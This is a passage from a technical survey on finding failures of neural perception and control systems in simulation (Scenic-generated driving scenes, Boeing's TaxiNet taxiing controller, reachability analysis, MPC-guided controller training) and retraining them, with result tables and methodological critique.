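| After round 1 | 98.8 / 99.1 | 82.0 / 92.2 | 59.2 / 84.1 | |
| After round 2 | 99.0 / 99.4 | 86.5 / 93.4 | 82.2 / 91.9 | 53.1 / 70.2 |
| After round 3 | 99.7 / 99.7 | 83.8 / 91.2 | 81.0 / 90.4 | 87.9 / 94.7 |

Retraining did not reduce performance on the original test set. In the third round, the detector lost a little of what it had gained on earlier failures. Adding 50% failures instead of 17% made this worse, and precision on the first-round failures was only 75.1%. Failures were also becoming harder to find. The first three searches took about 6, 14 and 26 hours, and Dreossi and colleagues stopped the fourth after more than 50 hours. They did not run the original detector on the failures from later rounds, so it is unclear whether retraining caused any of them.

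### Describing scenes with programs

Settings chosen independently can produce absurd scenes, such as cars parked sideways across a highway or overlapping in space. Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2018), in *Scenic*, introduced a programming language for describing which scenes are possible and how likely they are. A short program in its original syntax might read:

```
param time = (17*60, 19*60)
ego = Car
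Car offset by (-3, 3) @ (5, 15),
    facing (-10, 10) deg relative to roadDirection
```

The first line sets the time to a random value between 5 p.m. and 7 p.m., in minutes after midnight. The second places the camera car at a random point on a road. The last two place another car 5–15 m ahead and up to 3 m to either side, within 10° of the direction of traffic. Scenic draws random scenes from this description and discards any that break a requirement, such as the rule that cars can't overlap. A few lines can therefore produce thousands of different labeled pictures.

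Fremont and colleagues used Scenic with the video game Grand Theft Auto V to test whether a detector improves when its training set contains more hard scenes than usual. Their hard scenes showed one car partly hidden behind another. They started with 5,000 images taken while the game's software drove around at random, and replaced 250 of them with hard scenes. In a second experiment, they also generated the ordinary images with Scenic, placing two cars freely, and replaced 10–30% of them with hard scenes. They kept the training set the same size within each experiment and averaged the results over eight training runs.

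| Ordinary training pictures | Share of hard scenes | Ordinary test: precision / recall | Hard test: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random drives | 0% | 72.9 / 37.1 | 62.8 / 65.7 |
| Random drives | 5% | 73.1 / 37.0 | 68.9 / 67.3 |
| Two cars | 0% | 96.5 / 95.7 | 94.6 / 82.1 |
| Two cars | 10% | 95.3 / 96.2 | 93.9 / 86.9 |
| Two cars | 20% | 96.5 / 96.0 | 96.2 / 89.7 |
| Two cars | 30% | 96.5 / 96.5 | 96.0 / 90.1 |

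In the first experiment, precision on hard scenes rose by 6.1 points with almost no change on ordinary scenes. Recall rose slightly, but by well within the variation between runs. Part of the precision gain may have come from the new images resembling the hard test images in other ways, since the same program generated both and always showed exactly two cars. The second experiment is a better test because both kinds of training image came from Scenic. Recall on hard scenes rose by 8 points in that experiment, and most of the gain came from the first 20%. Average scores on ordinary scenes could stay the same even if the retrained model failed on some scenes it had handled before.

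Scenic can also help to generalize from a single failure. Fremont and colleagues took one picture in which a detector had mistaken a car for three cars, and wrote programs that varied some features while keeping others fixed. Changing the background left precision at 50.5%, while changing the car's model and color raised it to 80.3%. Further variations pointed to closeness to the camera and viewing angle as causes. They then replaced 10% of the 4,000 training pictures in three different ways and tested each new detector on ordinary scenes:

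| Replacement pictures | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9 | 92.7 |
| Cropped, mirrored and blurred copies of the failed picture | 78.7 | 92.1 |
| Cars close to the camera | 87.4 | 91.6 |
| Close cars seen at a shallow angle | 84.0 | 92.1 |

Training on copies of the failed picture made the detector worse, probably because it overfit to one scene. Training on images generated from the broadest description of the failure gave the highest precision, although recall fell by about one point. A useful training set therefore needs a description that is broader than the failure but still captures its cause.

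*Scenic* (2020) extends the language to describe how scenes change over time. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous driving, includes a tool that writes Scenic programs from a list of maneuvers and relative positions, so engineers no longer need to write every program by hand.

### Extracting rules from failures

Finding the cause of a failure by trying one program after another takes a lot of work. Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019) automated this step in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging*. They wrote four Scenic programs, generated 950 pictures from each, and labelled each picture by whether SqueezeDet succeeded or failed on it. Algorithms then searched for simple rules about the scene that separated the two groups. One builds a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the pictures with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the car is more than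 11 m away. Another finds anchors, which are conditions that almost guarantee a particular outcome for scenes similar to a given example.

In one scenario, a car stuck out over a traffic island beside the road. The detector handled 65.3% of these pictures correctly. The best rule for success amounted to the other car being more than about 11 m away, and the detector handled 89.4% of the pictures that satisfied it correctly. This figure was higher because the rule selected easier scenes; the detector was unchanged.

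Rules for failure are more useful for retraining. In the same scenario, the best one required the car to be a particular model, within 8.84 m and in a certain part of the road. Kim and colleagues added each rule to its program and generated 500 new pictures. The share that failed rose as follows:

| Scenario | Original program | With the failure rule |
|---|---|---|
| Car over a traffic island | 34.7% | 87.2% |
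| One car hiding another at a junction | 27.7% | 44.9% |
| Three cars merging into low sun | 38.3% | 83.4% |
| Car cutting in, with oncoming traffic | 10.4% | 57.3% |

The rule for the junction worked least well, possibly because the game added pedestrians that the program did not specify and the detector often mistook them for cars. Engineers could not remove these pedestrians or record where they were.

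The failure rules had very low recall on the test pictures, in some cases zero, so a training set built from one rule would leave out most of the detector's weaknesses. The camera also stayed in one place in each scenario, so a rule based on map coordinates may not apply elsewhere. Kim and colleagues proposed using the refined programs for retraining but did not test this.

### Rendered and real pictures

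Dreossi, Fremont and their colleagues trained and tested their detectors on artificial pictures, so their results don't show how much retraining would help on real roads. Real pictures differ in how objects look, how the camera behaves and how cluttered the background is. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026), a review, reports that detectors trained on synthetic pictures often perform much worse on real ones. *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) found that detectors for event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of whole pictures, also did poorly on real recordings when trained only on simulated ones. Adding even small amounts of real data helped markedly.

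The difference affects the search as well as the training. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey, warns that it can change whether a system passes or fails an individual test. A detector may fail on a rendered shadow that looks wrong but handle real shadows well, in which case retraining would compensate for a fault in the simulator. One way to check is to compare matched images. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) does this with real road recordings and rendered copies that follow the same camera path. It runs the same networks on both without retraining them, so only the rendering differs.

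### Repairs with generated pictures

Recent methods often replace the simulator with an image or video generator trained on real pictures. *SafeFix* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) edits real training pictures to show rare features that a classifier handles badly. It looks for groups that make up less than 5% of the data and on which the classifier's accuracy is below average. A diffusion model then changes the relevant feature, such as hair color, while keeping the original outline. A second model, which can answer questions about pictures, rejects edits that failed or changed the correct label.

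The number of weak groups fell from 10 to 4 for a classifier that judged whether people were wearing lipstick, and from 13 to 7 for one that recognized ten kinds of object. These are net figures, so some of the remaining groups could be new. Xu and colleagues also tested whether it mattered that the added pictures showed a group diagnosed as weak. For a third classifier, people with yellow hair were a weak group, and adding edited pictures of them raised accuracy on that group by 5.14 points. People with red hair were just as much a minority in the data but were not a weak group, and adding pictures of them lowered accuracy on that group by 0.81 points.

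Video generators can do the same for driving. In *M4World*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) addressed trucks carrying whole trees, which hide most of the vehicle from behind. They had found fewer than five such clips in hundreds of thousands of hours of driving. After adapting their generator to a few real examples, they added 500 generated clips to 50,000 real ones. The retrained detector found 69 of 99 labeled instances of these trucks, compared with 1 before. Average accuracy on ordinary objects was nearly unchanged, at 66.8% compared with 66.7%. With so few real clips, the 99 labels probably cover only a handful of different trucks, so recall on other trucks could be quite different.

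Such gains should be measured against a detector trained for the same amount of time on real images alone. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks*, point out that earlier studies usually trained first on synthetic images and then on real ones, which gave the detector twice as much training as the real-only version. They used nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, and measured mean average precision (mAP), which combines precision and recall across object types. With the training time doubled, a detector trained only on real data scored 38.4, higher than detectors trained with data from any of the five earlier generators. Their own method, which inserts 3D objects into real videos, scored 38.7 after adding 420 edited samples to 28,130 real ones. With the normal training time, it raised the score from 34.5 to 36.1,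 so doubling the training time reduced its benefit from 1.6 points to 0.3.

*DriveDreamer-RSI* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) runs the full loop on nuScenes. Each round picks the 75 validation scenes where the detector does worst and finds training scenes with similar layouts. An AI agent based on GPT-6 adds object types the detector misses, or changes the weather, and a video generator turns each edited picture into a clip. Real data alone gave an mAP of 39.8. Regenerating almost the whole training set without targeting raised it to 41.9, while three targeted rounds reached 46.0 with about half as many generated frames.

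The targeting may not account for all of that difference, because the untargeted videos kept the original scenes and had no added objects. Yao and colleagues compared targeted scenes with randomly chosen ones only by how often the agent inserted objects and how many it added, not by how well the resulting detectors performed. They also used the same 150 validation scenes to choose the targets and to measure the improvement. They never trained on those scenes directly, but they tailored the training data to the detector's weaknesses on them, so the gain on unseen scenes could be smaller.

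Generated pictures also lack one of the simulator's main advantages, that the picture and its labels come from the same instructions. In one test by Yao and colleagues, the agent planned all its edits in advance without checking the results. In 117 of 1,248 attempts to insert an object, the target area did not change at all, but the program still accepted the edit. Training on these pictures would train the detector to report objects that aren't there. Letting the agent check each result and retry reduces such errors.

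A harder problem is that video generators learn mostly from uneventful driving. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) argues that recorded drives give the generators too few examples of how dangerous events unfold. The generated clips may therefore be least realistic for these events, where real training data is also scarcest.

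## Falsifying and retraining the TaxiNet aircraft taxiing controller

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that uses a single camera to steer an aircraft along the centerline of a runway. It runs in closed loop, meaning its steering affects what the camera sees next. The experiments on car detectors used fixed images, so they could not show whether better detection would make a moving vehicle safer. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested TaxiNet, diagnosed its failures and retrained it.

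### The prototype and the test

TaxiNet's camera sits on the right wing and faces forward. A neural network uses each picture to estimate the aircraft's offset from the centerline, called the cross-track error, and its heading error. A handwritten rule converts the two estimates into a steering angle. In the tests, the flight simulator X-Plane rendered the pictures and simulated the aircraft's motion.

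Boeing gave researchers at the University of California a trained network without telling them which images it had been trained on, so they could not aim their tests at known gaps in the training data. After the first experiments, Boeing disclosed the training setup, and the researchers trained their own version and repeated the experiments. The published figures are for this version, which behaved much like Boeing's.

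Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 m of the centerline. Many of the tests started the aircraft farther away than that, so Fremont and colleagues also wrote a weaker specification. It requires the aircraft to come within 1.5 m of the line in the first 10 seconds and stay there until the end of the run. Each run lasted 30 seconds, so the aircraft has to be within 1.5 m for the whole of the last 20 seconds:

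robustness = minimum from 10 s to 30 s of (1.5 − |cross-track error|)

Each scenario had six parameters: the aircraft's starting distances along the runway and from the centerline, its heading, the time of day, the type of cloud and the amount of rain. A Scenic program chose the time at random between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. Two thirds of the scenarios were dry, with any of six cloud types, and the rest had rain and a cloud type that can produce it. The aircraft started anywhere in the first 2,000 m of the runway, up to 8 m to either side of the centerline and up to 30° off its direction. It could reach the centerline in time from all of these positions, so the test did not include unavoidable failures.

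In more than 4,000 random runs, the aircraft met the weaker specification 55.2% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time. The runs that violated the weaker specification provided about 1,800 counterexamples. Failures were common enough to find by random sampling, and the difficult part was working out what had caused them.

### Dim light, a shadow and an intersection

Fremont and colleagues plotted the robustness value against each parameter. Almost every run in the late morning passed, but TaxiNet consistently failed to follow the line in the early morning, when the light was dim.

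The afternoon results were harder to explain. At 8 a.m. TaxiNet did much worse under dark stratus clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 p.m. it did worse under the clear sky. Brightness could not be the reason, because TaxiNet did very well at noon. The researchers compared pictures from different times and noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the frame shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. Clouds make the shadow much fainter.

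To test this idea, they fixed the aircraft's starting position, removed the clouds and varied only the time of day, using Halton sampling to space the times evenly. Performance fluctuated strongly in the afternoon, but the fluctuations disappeared when they repeated the test with shadows switched off in X-Plane. Because only the shadows changed, this result is much stronger evidence that shadows were the cause than a pattern in an error table would be.

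*Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, by He, Yu and colleagues, reports the same weakness in a similar centerline tracker. Its developers had trained the network on pictures taken at 9 a.m. The success rate was high from then until about 1 p.m. and dropped sharply once the wing began to cast a shadow on the runway.

The aircraft's starting distance along the runway mattered only between about 1,350 and 1,500 m. In that range, the median robustness fell to around −30, which means a typical run ended up more than 30 m from the centerline. The airport map shows that another runway crosses this one at about 1,450 m, and neither the centerline nor the edge markings are clear in pictures from the crossing.

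Other taxiing networks also have trouble where paint is missing. *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (Byun, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) ranked pictures by how uncertain a version of TaxiNet was about them, and a picture from an intersection without a visible centerline ranked high. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) used small image disturbances to push an aircraft that used a much smaller network off a taxiway. A sequence of disturbances worked when the aircraft crossed the centerline in a gap between two dashes but not when it crossed elsewhere.

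The intersection accounts for only a small part of the original failure rate. Starts between 1,350 and 1,500 m made up about 7.5% of the runs, while 44.8% of all runs failed. But that share reflects the test's design, and an aircraft that taxied the full length of the runway would cross the intersection on every trip.

Camera faults can also cause failures, but the six parameters did not cover them. He and his colleagues placed a small black square over part of the picture to imitate dirt or an insect on the lens. The square made little difference in most positions, but performance dropped drastically when it was near the horizon or the aircraft's front wheel.

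Before retraining, Fremont and colleagues checked which component was at fault. They replaced the network's estimates with the true cross-track and heading errors and reran the counterexamples. The aircraft met the specification every time, so they concluded that the network's wrong estimates had caused all the failures.

This result shows that the steering rule works when its inputs are right, but it doesn't rule out repairs other than retraining the network. Ghosh and colleagues' lane-keeping car needed only new steering gains, but that repair relied on an accurate heading, and TaxiNet may get both of its estimates wrong when a picture has no clear markings.

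### Retraining with new images

Fremont and colleagues first trained a new network, the generic model, on a new set of images. They drew scenarios from the same Scenic program they had used for testing and took one image from each, labeled with the true position and heading. A variant, the Halton model, used evenly spaced scenarios instead of random ones. Both models had the same number of training images and the same training settings as the original.

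They then trained a specialized model with more images from the parts of the runway where the Halton model still did badly. Finally, they continued training the generic model with three kinds of extra images. The table shows the results for all these versions.

| Version | Training images | Met the specification | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Boeing's selection | 55.2% | 9.1% |
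| Generic | Random scenarios from the test program | 82% | 3.9% |
| Halton | Evenly spaced scenarios from the test program | 83% | 0.6% |
| Specialized | More from the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |
| Generic, trained further | 20% more generic images | 85% | not reported |
| Generic, trained further | 20% more from a learned failure distribution | 82% | not reported |
| Generic, trained further | 20% more from the intersection | 73% | not reported |

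The generic images raised the success rate by 27 percentage points, out of a total gain of 31 for the best model. They also removed the dependence on time of day and clouds, making performance consistent throughout the day for each cloud type. Yet the researchers could have generated the same training set without running any tests, because the Scenic program already described the conditions in which the aircraft was supposed to work. The generic images probably helped because the original images covered too few of those conditions.

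The generic model also had an advantage because, unlike the original model, it was trained on the same distribution of scenarios that the test used. The gain therefore applies to this runway in daylight and could be smaller at another airport.

The Halton model met the specification about as often as the generic one, but the aircraft left the runway in only 0.6% of runs, compared with 3.9% for the generic model. Fremont and colleagues do not explain the difference. The evenly spaced Halton samples may have included cases that random sampling missed, such as a rare combination of position and heading. The difference could also be due to chance in training, since two networks trained on similar data can fail in different places.

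Of the three new models, only the specialized one used the findings from testing. Its training program changed the probability of each stretch of runway. The last column of the next table shows a distribution that the researchers later obtained automatically.

| Starting distance | Generic | Specialized | Learned failure distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–400 m | 20% | 35% | about 5% |
| 400–1,200 m | 40% | 10% | almost none |
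| 1,200–1,600 m | 20% | 50% | about 95% |
| 1,600–2,000 m | 20% | 5% | almost none |

After retraining, the specialized model rarely left the runway near the intersection, whereas the original typically veered off it. The specialized model still tended to deviate by several meters, so a typical run there violated the 1.5 m limit.

Over the rest of the runway, the specialized model did worse than both the generic and the Halton models. Fremont and colleagues suggest that further improvement might need a larger training set. The mix of training images supports this, because the set stayed the same size and the additional images of the intersection and the start of the runway replaced images of other places. The stretches from 400 to 1,200 m and from 1,600 to 2,000 m make up 60% of the runway but supplied only 15% of the specialized images, a quarter of their previous share.

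The overall success rate does not show this loss, because it rose from 83% to 86%. Fremont and colleagues attribute the rise to better performance near the intersection. But a run that deviates by several meters still counts as a failure, so the extra successes must come from a minority of runs there or from other places. The study does not report success rates by position, which would settle this. It also does not compare the old and new models run by run, so it is unknown how many runs succeeded before retraining but failed after it. Runway departures fell from 0.6% to 0.5%, a difference of about four runs in 4,000 that could easily be sampling noise.

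### Adding failures to an existing training set

To write the specialized program, someone had to look at the plots and choose the new probabilities. Fremont and colleagues also tried to learn a program automatically by applying the cross-entropy method to the generic model for about 1,200 runs. The method converged on scenarios where the model failed. About 79% of the starting positions in the learned distribution lay between 1,400 and 1,600 m, 16% between 1,200 and 1,400 m, and 5% in the first 200 m. The plots had shown the generic and Halton models doing worst in the same places, so the method found the weaknesses without anyone inspecting the results.

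Fremont and colleagues then trained the generic model further, using what the search had found. They enlarged its training and validation sets by 20% and continued training for 20 epochs, or passes through the data. Adding more generic images, as a baseline, raised the success rate from 82% to 85%. Adding images from the learned failure distribution left it at 82%, and adding images from between 1,350 and 1,550 m, around the intersection, lowered it to 73%.

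This experiment is more informative than most because its baseline is a model given extra training on the same number of ordinary images. The model trained further on images from the learned distribution scored about the same as the generic model, but three points lower than the baseline. Extra training on the intersection images left the model twelve points below the baseline and nine points below the generic model.

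Fremont and colleagues attribute the baseline's improvement to its larger training set. They conclude that they could not do better by adding failures to an existing set than by generating a larger one from scratch. They do not explain why the intersection images did so much harm.

An excess of intersection images does not seem to explain why the model trained on the expanded generic set scored 73% and the one trained on the specialized set scored 86%, because the intersection made up the same share of both sets. The 200 m around it supplied 10% of the original generic set. Adding 20% more images, all from that stretch, raised its share to (10 + 20) / 120, or 25%. In the specialized set, half of the images came from a 400 m stretch that contains the same 200 m, so those 200 m also supplied 25%. The weaker model also had more images from the rest of the runway, because it kept the whole generic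 set.

The difference must therefore have another cause. The specialized model was a new network, while the weaker one had already finished training on generic images before training on the additional ones. Further training on a changed mixture can overwrite what a network has learned. The validation sets, which engineers use to judge progress during training, also differed. The specialized model kept the generic set, while the weaker model's set contained additional intersection images, which could have favored a version of the network that performed better at the intersection but worse elsewhere.

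The pictures may also have been a problem. If the markings are hidden, a network can reduce its error only by using other cues, such as the edge of the grass or buildings on the horizon, which may cause errors elsewhere. Chance may also have affected the results, as each score appears to come from a single trained network. Training several networks of each kind, with and without the changed validation set, would help separate these explanations.

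Byun and colleagues made a similar comparison with two other versions of TaxiNet, though only on fixed images. They estimated the network's uncertainty about an image by running the network on it 10 or 100 times with different neurons randomly switched off and measuring how much the outputs varied. This requires no labels, so engineers can use it to decide which images are worth labeling. Byun and colleagues added 400 of the most uncertain images to a training set of 40,000 and compared the result with that of adding 400 random ones. An estimate counted as correct if its average error was at most 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1.

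| Network | Before retraining | 400 random images | 400 uncertain images (10 runs) | 400 uncertain images (100 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 97.73% | 99.86% | 99.84% | 99.89% |
| SimpleNet | 90.53% | 99.05% | 99.71% | 99.56% |

For MobileNet, the choice of images made almost no difference. For SimpleNet, retraining on uncertain images left an error of 0.29% or 0.44%, compared with 0.95% for random images, but random images also removed most of the original errors. Byun and colleagues were unable to retrain the networks repeatedly, and they describe the results as preliminary. As in the experiments by Fremont and colleagues, most of the benefit came from adding images from the conditions used in testing, whether or not those images were difficult for the network.

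### Finding failures by reachability analysis

Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, retrained TaxiNet on failures that they had found in a different way. Reachability analysis calculates the whole set of states from which a system will fail, instead of searching for failing runs one at a time. Here a state consists of the aircraft's distance from the centerline, its distance along the runway and its heading. The aircraft moves at 5 m/s, and the steering rule sets its turning rate from the network's two estimates:

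turning rate = tan(−0.74 × estimated cross-track error − 0.44 × estimated heading error)

A failure means leaving the runway. On their main test runway, at Grant County International Airport (KMWH) in Washington State, this happens 10 m from the centerline. Each state has a value:

V = minimum over the next 10 s of (10 − |cross-track error|)

This is the robustness value of the run that starts from that state, with a limit of 10 m instead of 1.5 m. The states with a value of zero or less form the failure set, known in the reachability literature as the backward reachable tube.

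Calculating V directly would require a full simulation from every state, with a new picture at every step. Reachability analysis avoids this by using the relation between one state and the next:

V(state, time left) = min(10 − |cross-track error|, V(next state, time left − one step))

Suppose an aircraft is 9 m to the right of the centerline and points 30° to the right. It moves sideways at 2.5 m/s and will cross the edge in 0.4 seconds unless it turns very sharply. If it can't turn in time, that state belongs to the failure set, and so does every state from which the controller steers the aircraft into it. Working backward in this way eventually leads to states that look harmless, such as one in which the aircraft is near the centerline but about to follow the wrong marking.

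Finding the next state requires only the steering command for the current state, which depends on a single picture. Chakraborty and colleagues sampled about a million states, covering morning, evening and night under both clear and overcast skies. They rendered a picture of each and recorded the command that TaxiNet produced. They then trained a separate network to approximate V for all states and conditions. The process took about 15 hours. They estimate that simulating a million full runs would have taken about 70 days.

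The second network only approximates the true values, so the method could misclassify states close to the boundary of the failure set. The calculation also covers only 10 seconds, so it misses failures that take longer to develop.

Some failures had little to do with vision. An aircraft that started too close to the runway's edge, especially one pointing toward it, could not turn back in time. Other failures depended on the time of day. In the morning, TaxiNet mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centerline and steered toward it. At night the marking was too dark to see, and the aircraft taxied successfully from the same starting point. From other starting points, the aircraft succeeded in the morning but failed at night because TaxiNet could not see the centerline. The failures were also asymmetric, because the camera on the right wing has a better view of the centerline from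 the left side of the runway. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022), which used a slower calculation, had already found the problems near the runway edge and with the camera's position.

Unlike in the results of Fremont and colleagues, the aircraft's shadow had no significant effect here, although it was visible in the evening pictures, and clouds made little difference. Several networks are called TaxiNet, and this one received pictures that a filter had averaged and reduced in size. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the small effect of clouds to the filter, which may also have softened the shadow. A list of failure modes therefore applies to a particular network and its image processing, and engineers can't assume that another version needs the same repair.

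### Retraining on the failure set

To make new training data, Chakraborty and colleagues took images from the failure set for the KMWH runway under clear skies, in the morning and at night. They labeled each image with the true cross-track and heading errors and added it to the public dataset used to train the original network. They repeated the failure images enough to influence the training, while the original images helped preserve what the network had already learned. They then continued training the existing network with the same settings as before.

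Overall, the volume of the failure set shrank by 20%. On the KMWH runway, which supplied the new images, sample runs from the retrained system showed significantly fewer failures. The volume counts every state equally, so the failure rate in real taxiing could fall by more or less than 20%. Failure is unavoidable from some states in the set, however good the estimates are, which limits how far retraining could shrink the set.

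The results were mixed on a runway at Atlanta's airport (KATL), which had supplied none of the new images. The network's average prediction error fell by 10% over 125 random runs, and some states that had led off the runway became safe. However, according to the approximate calculation, one region of starting positions and headings that was safe with the original controller became unsafe with the retrained one. The study does not report how large this region was compared with the improved one. Some runs with the retrained system also failed where another runway merged from the right, a feature that the added images did not contain.

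Chakraborty and colleagues present the region that got worse as an example of catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases earlier learning. That explanation applies only if the network had learned to handle such scenes. If the original images did not include the Atlanta runway, the network's earlier success there came from generalization, and the added KMWH images may have made the network more specialized for one airport.

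The experiment also lacks the comparison that was so informative in Fremont and colleagues' study. The researchers did not retrain TaxiNet for the same time with an equal number of ordinary images from KMWH, which might have reduced the failure set by as much. They also did not try retraining with images chosen by the size of the network's error. Their analysis gives good reason to expect these to be less useful, since some large errors did not lead the aircraft off the runway and some small ones did.

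Chakraborty and colleagues achieved a larger improvement in the same study without retraining TaxiNet. They trained a classifier to recognize pictures from the failure set, and slowed the aircraft by 0.01 m/s each time it flagged one. This fallback shrank the failure set from 25.75% of the states to 14.83%, a reduction of 42%. *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023), an earlier version of the study with only preliminary results on retraining, reports a weaker result, 18.24%, for a similar fallback.

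The fallback has a different drawback. A false alarm slows an aircraft that was in no danger, and repeated ones can bring it to a stop. In clear evening conditions on a San Francisco runway that was not in its training data, the classifier caught 99.9% of the dangerous pictures but classified only 72.3% of all pictures correctly, so most of its mistakes there were false alarms. Retraining avoids these false alarms, but a faulty retrained network fails without warning.

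### Work since 2024

No later study appears to have retrained TaxiNet on failures found by a search. Recent research has mostly taken the network's errors as given. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) adds a shield that restricts the aircraft's actions to allow for errors in the estimated position. Its taxiing network was trained with ordinary data augmentation (mirrored images, small changes in brightness and contrast, and added noise), which did not target known failures. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses TinyTaxiNet, a small version of the network, to test a verification method.

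Boeing has continued to work on automatic taxiing. In tests with NASA in California, a single-engine Cessna taxied along a real runway while its pilots mostly kept their hands off the controls (Boeing, 2025). The system combines digital taxi instructions with sensor data. Boeing's account does not mention TaxiNet or report a failure rate, so the simulated results remain the only measure of how retraining affected the prototype. Fremont and colleagues called the prototype's final failure rate of 14% clearly too high for a safety-critical system, but they had completed only one round of the loop. They planned to try further rounds, more training images and a more complex network.

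## Retraining controllers on failed trajectories

A simulator can label a perception system's failures with the right answers, but a controller's failed run doesn't show which actions would have prevented the failure.

The decisive mistake may also come long before the violation. Suppose a car traveling at 20 m/s toward a stopped vehicle can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 40 m to stop. If it starts braking 30 m away, it will crash, even though full braking is the right action at every step from then on. The actions that need correcting came earlier, while the run still looked safe.

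Often no single action causes the failure. In *MDPFuzz*, Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021) made a simulated car steer fully left or right in randomly chosen frames of ten-second runs. Changing one frame in 100 caused no collisions in 1,000 runs, and changing half the frames caused collisions in only 11.5% of runs. Engineers therefore need a source of better actions and a way to choose which states to apply them in.

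### Asking a slower controller

One source of training labels is model predictive control (MPC). At each step, an MPC program uses equations for the vehicle's motion to calculate the best sequence of actions over a short period. It applies only the first action, then repeats the calculation from the new state. This is often too slow for real-time use, but it can still label training data.

Clavière, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan (2019), in *Trajectory Tracking Control for Robotic Vehicles Using Counterexample Guided Training*, trained small networks to imitate an MPC controller that steered a simulated car or quadrotor along a fixed path. The specification required the vehicle to stay within a set distance of the path and keep moving toward its end. Their loop has four steps:

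1. The MPC controller labels an initial set of states, 200 for the car and 100 for the quadrotor, and a network learns from them.
2. A search looks for starting states from which the network violates the specification.
3. The MPC controller calculates an action for states along the failed runs. The procedure keeps states where this action differs enough from the network's, and adds 100 examples for the car or 50 for the quadrotor.
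4. The network trains on all the data so far, because training only on the latest failures could make it forget what it already did well.

The loop succeeds when the search finds no counterexamples within a fixed number of trials, and otherwise stops after 25 rounds. It can correct any step where the two controllers disagree, so it doesn't need to identify which mistake caused the failure.

Clavière and colleagues tried 25 tasks with each vehicle. The loop succeeded in 20 of the car tasks and 24 of the quadrotor tasks, and 40 of these 44 successes took five rounds or fewer. In all five failed car tasks, the network's first layer had only three or four neurons. The failed quadrotor task had by far the most sharply curved path. More examples may not help if a network is too small to reproduce the right actions, but they did not retry the failed tasks with larger networks.

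Successful retraining also depends on how well the search finds counterexamples. The method uses a gradient search that regularly restarts from random states to avoid getting stuck. For each of ten quadrotor networks from the training process, this search found between 7 and 47 counterexamples, while 250 random runs found none for any of them. A loop with random testing would probably have stopped too early. However, for one car network, random testing found two counterexamples and the gradient search found none, so a loop with gradient search could also have accepted a faulty network.

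The study does not report failure rates for the finished networks. The MPC controller that supplies the training labels is designed to stay close to the path, but its calculation doesn't account for disturbances or the specification's limits, so its labels could sometimes lead to a violation.

### Restarting from the early states of failed runs

*Learning Distributed Controllers for V-Formation* also uses an MPC controller as the teacher, but has it complete whole runs. If the neural controller fails to bring the seven agents into a V in a 50-step test run, the MPC controller takes over from each of the first k states of that run and steers the agents for 50 steps. With k = 10, one failed run produces 10 × 50 × 7 = 3,500 examples, each pairing a state with the right acceleration.

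The last states of a failed run are poor starting points because too few steps remain to show whether the neural controller could have recovered. Many of them, such as a flock that has split into separate groups, also arise only after a series of bad decisions, so an improved controller would never encounter them. A very small k is no better, because the neural controller may act sensibly for nine steps and make its decisive mistake at the tenth. The MPC controller might never reach that tenth state if it started from the beginning of the run.

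The study compared three values of k. The table shows the number of failures in 10,000 runs.

| | k = 10, 23,000 initial training runs | k = 10, 50,000 initial runs | k = 30, 50,000 initial runs | k = 35, 50,000 initial runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 1,493 | 992 | 992 | 992 |
| Round 1 | 1,097 | 890 | 784 | 698 |
| Round 2 | 888 | 778 | 667 | 612 |
| Round 3 | 888 | 709 | 599 | 549 |
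| Round 4 | | 696 | 505 | 484 |
| Round 5 | | 696 | 505 | 484 |

A larger k gave better results, but it also produced more training data, so the table doesn't show how much of the benefit came from using later states. In all four experiments, the numbers at the bottom of the table repeat exactly, which is odd because chance alone would normally change the count by a few dozen if each round used new random starting states. If the tests reused the same starting states, the failed ones had already supplied training data, and the later results are too favorable.

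Unlike most of this research, the study also trained a comparison controller on as much data as the retrained one, about 1.1 million samples, but all from ordinary MPC runs. That controller failed 949 times in 10,000, compared with 484 for the retrained one, so tripling the amount of ordinary data removed only 43 of the original 992 failures. With 15 agents, the retrained controller still did better, succeeding 84% of the time compared with 75%.

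This is the opposite of the TaxiNet result, where adding ordinary images worked better than adding failures. A likely reason is that ordinary MPC runs contain only states that a good controller reaches, so they contain no examples of recovering from the neural controller's mistakes. TaxiNet's ordinary images, by contrast, already included aircraft far from the centerline or pointing the wrong way. Restarting the MPC controller from states on the neural controller's successful runs would test this explanation, because the neural controller reached those states too.

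### Searching for corrected actions

MPC requires equations for the system's motion, which engineers may not have for a complicated simulator. *AUTOREPAIR* (Lyu, Song et al., 2023) instead finds corrections by simulating each failed run again with different actions. It identifies when the run violates the specification, then replaces the controller's output over an interval that starts no later than the violation. In a cruise-control example where the car gets too close to the one in front, the correction makes it brake earlier.

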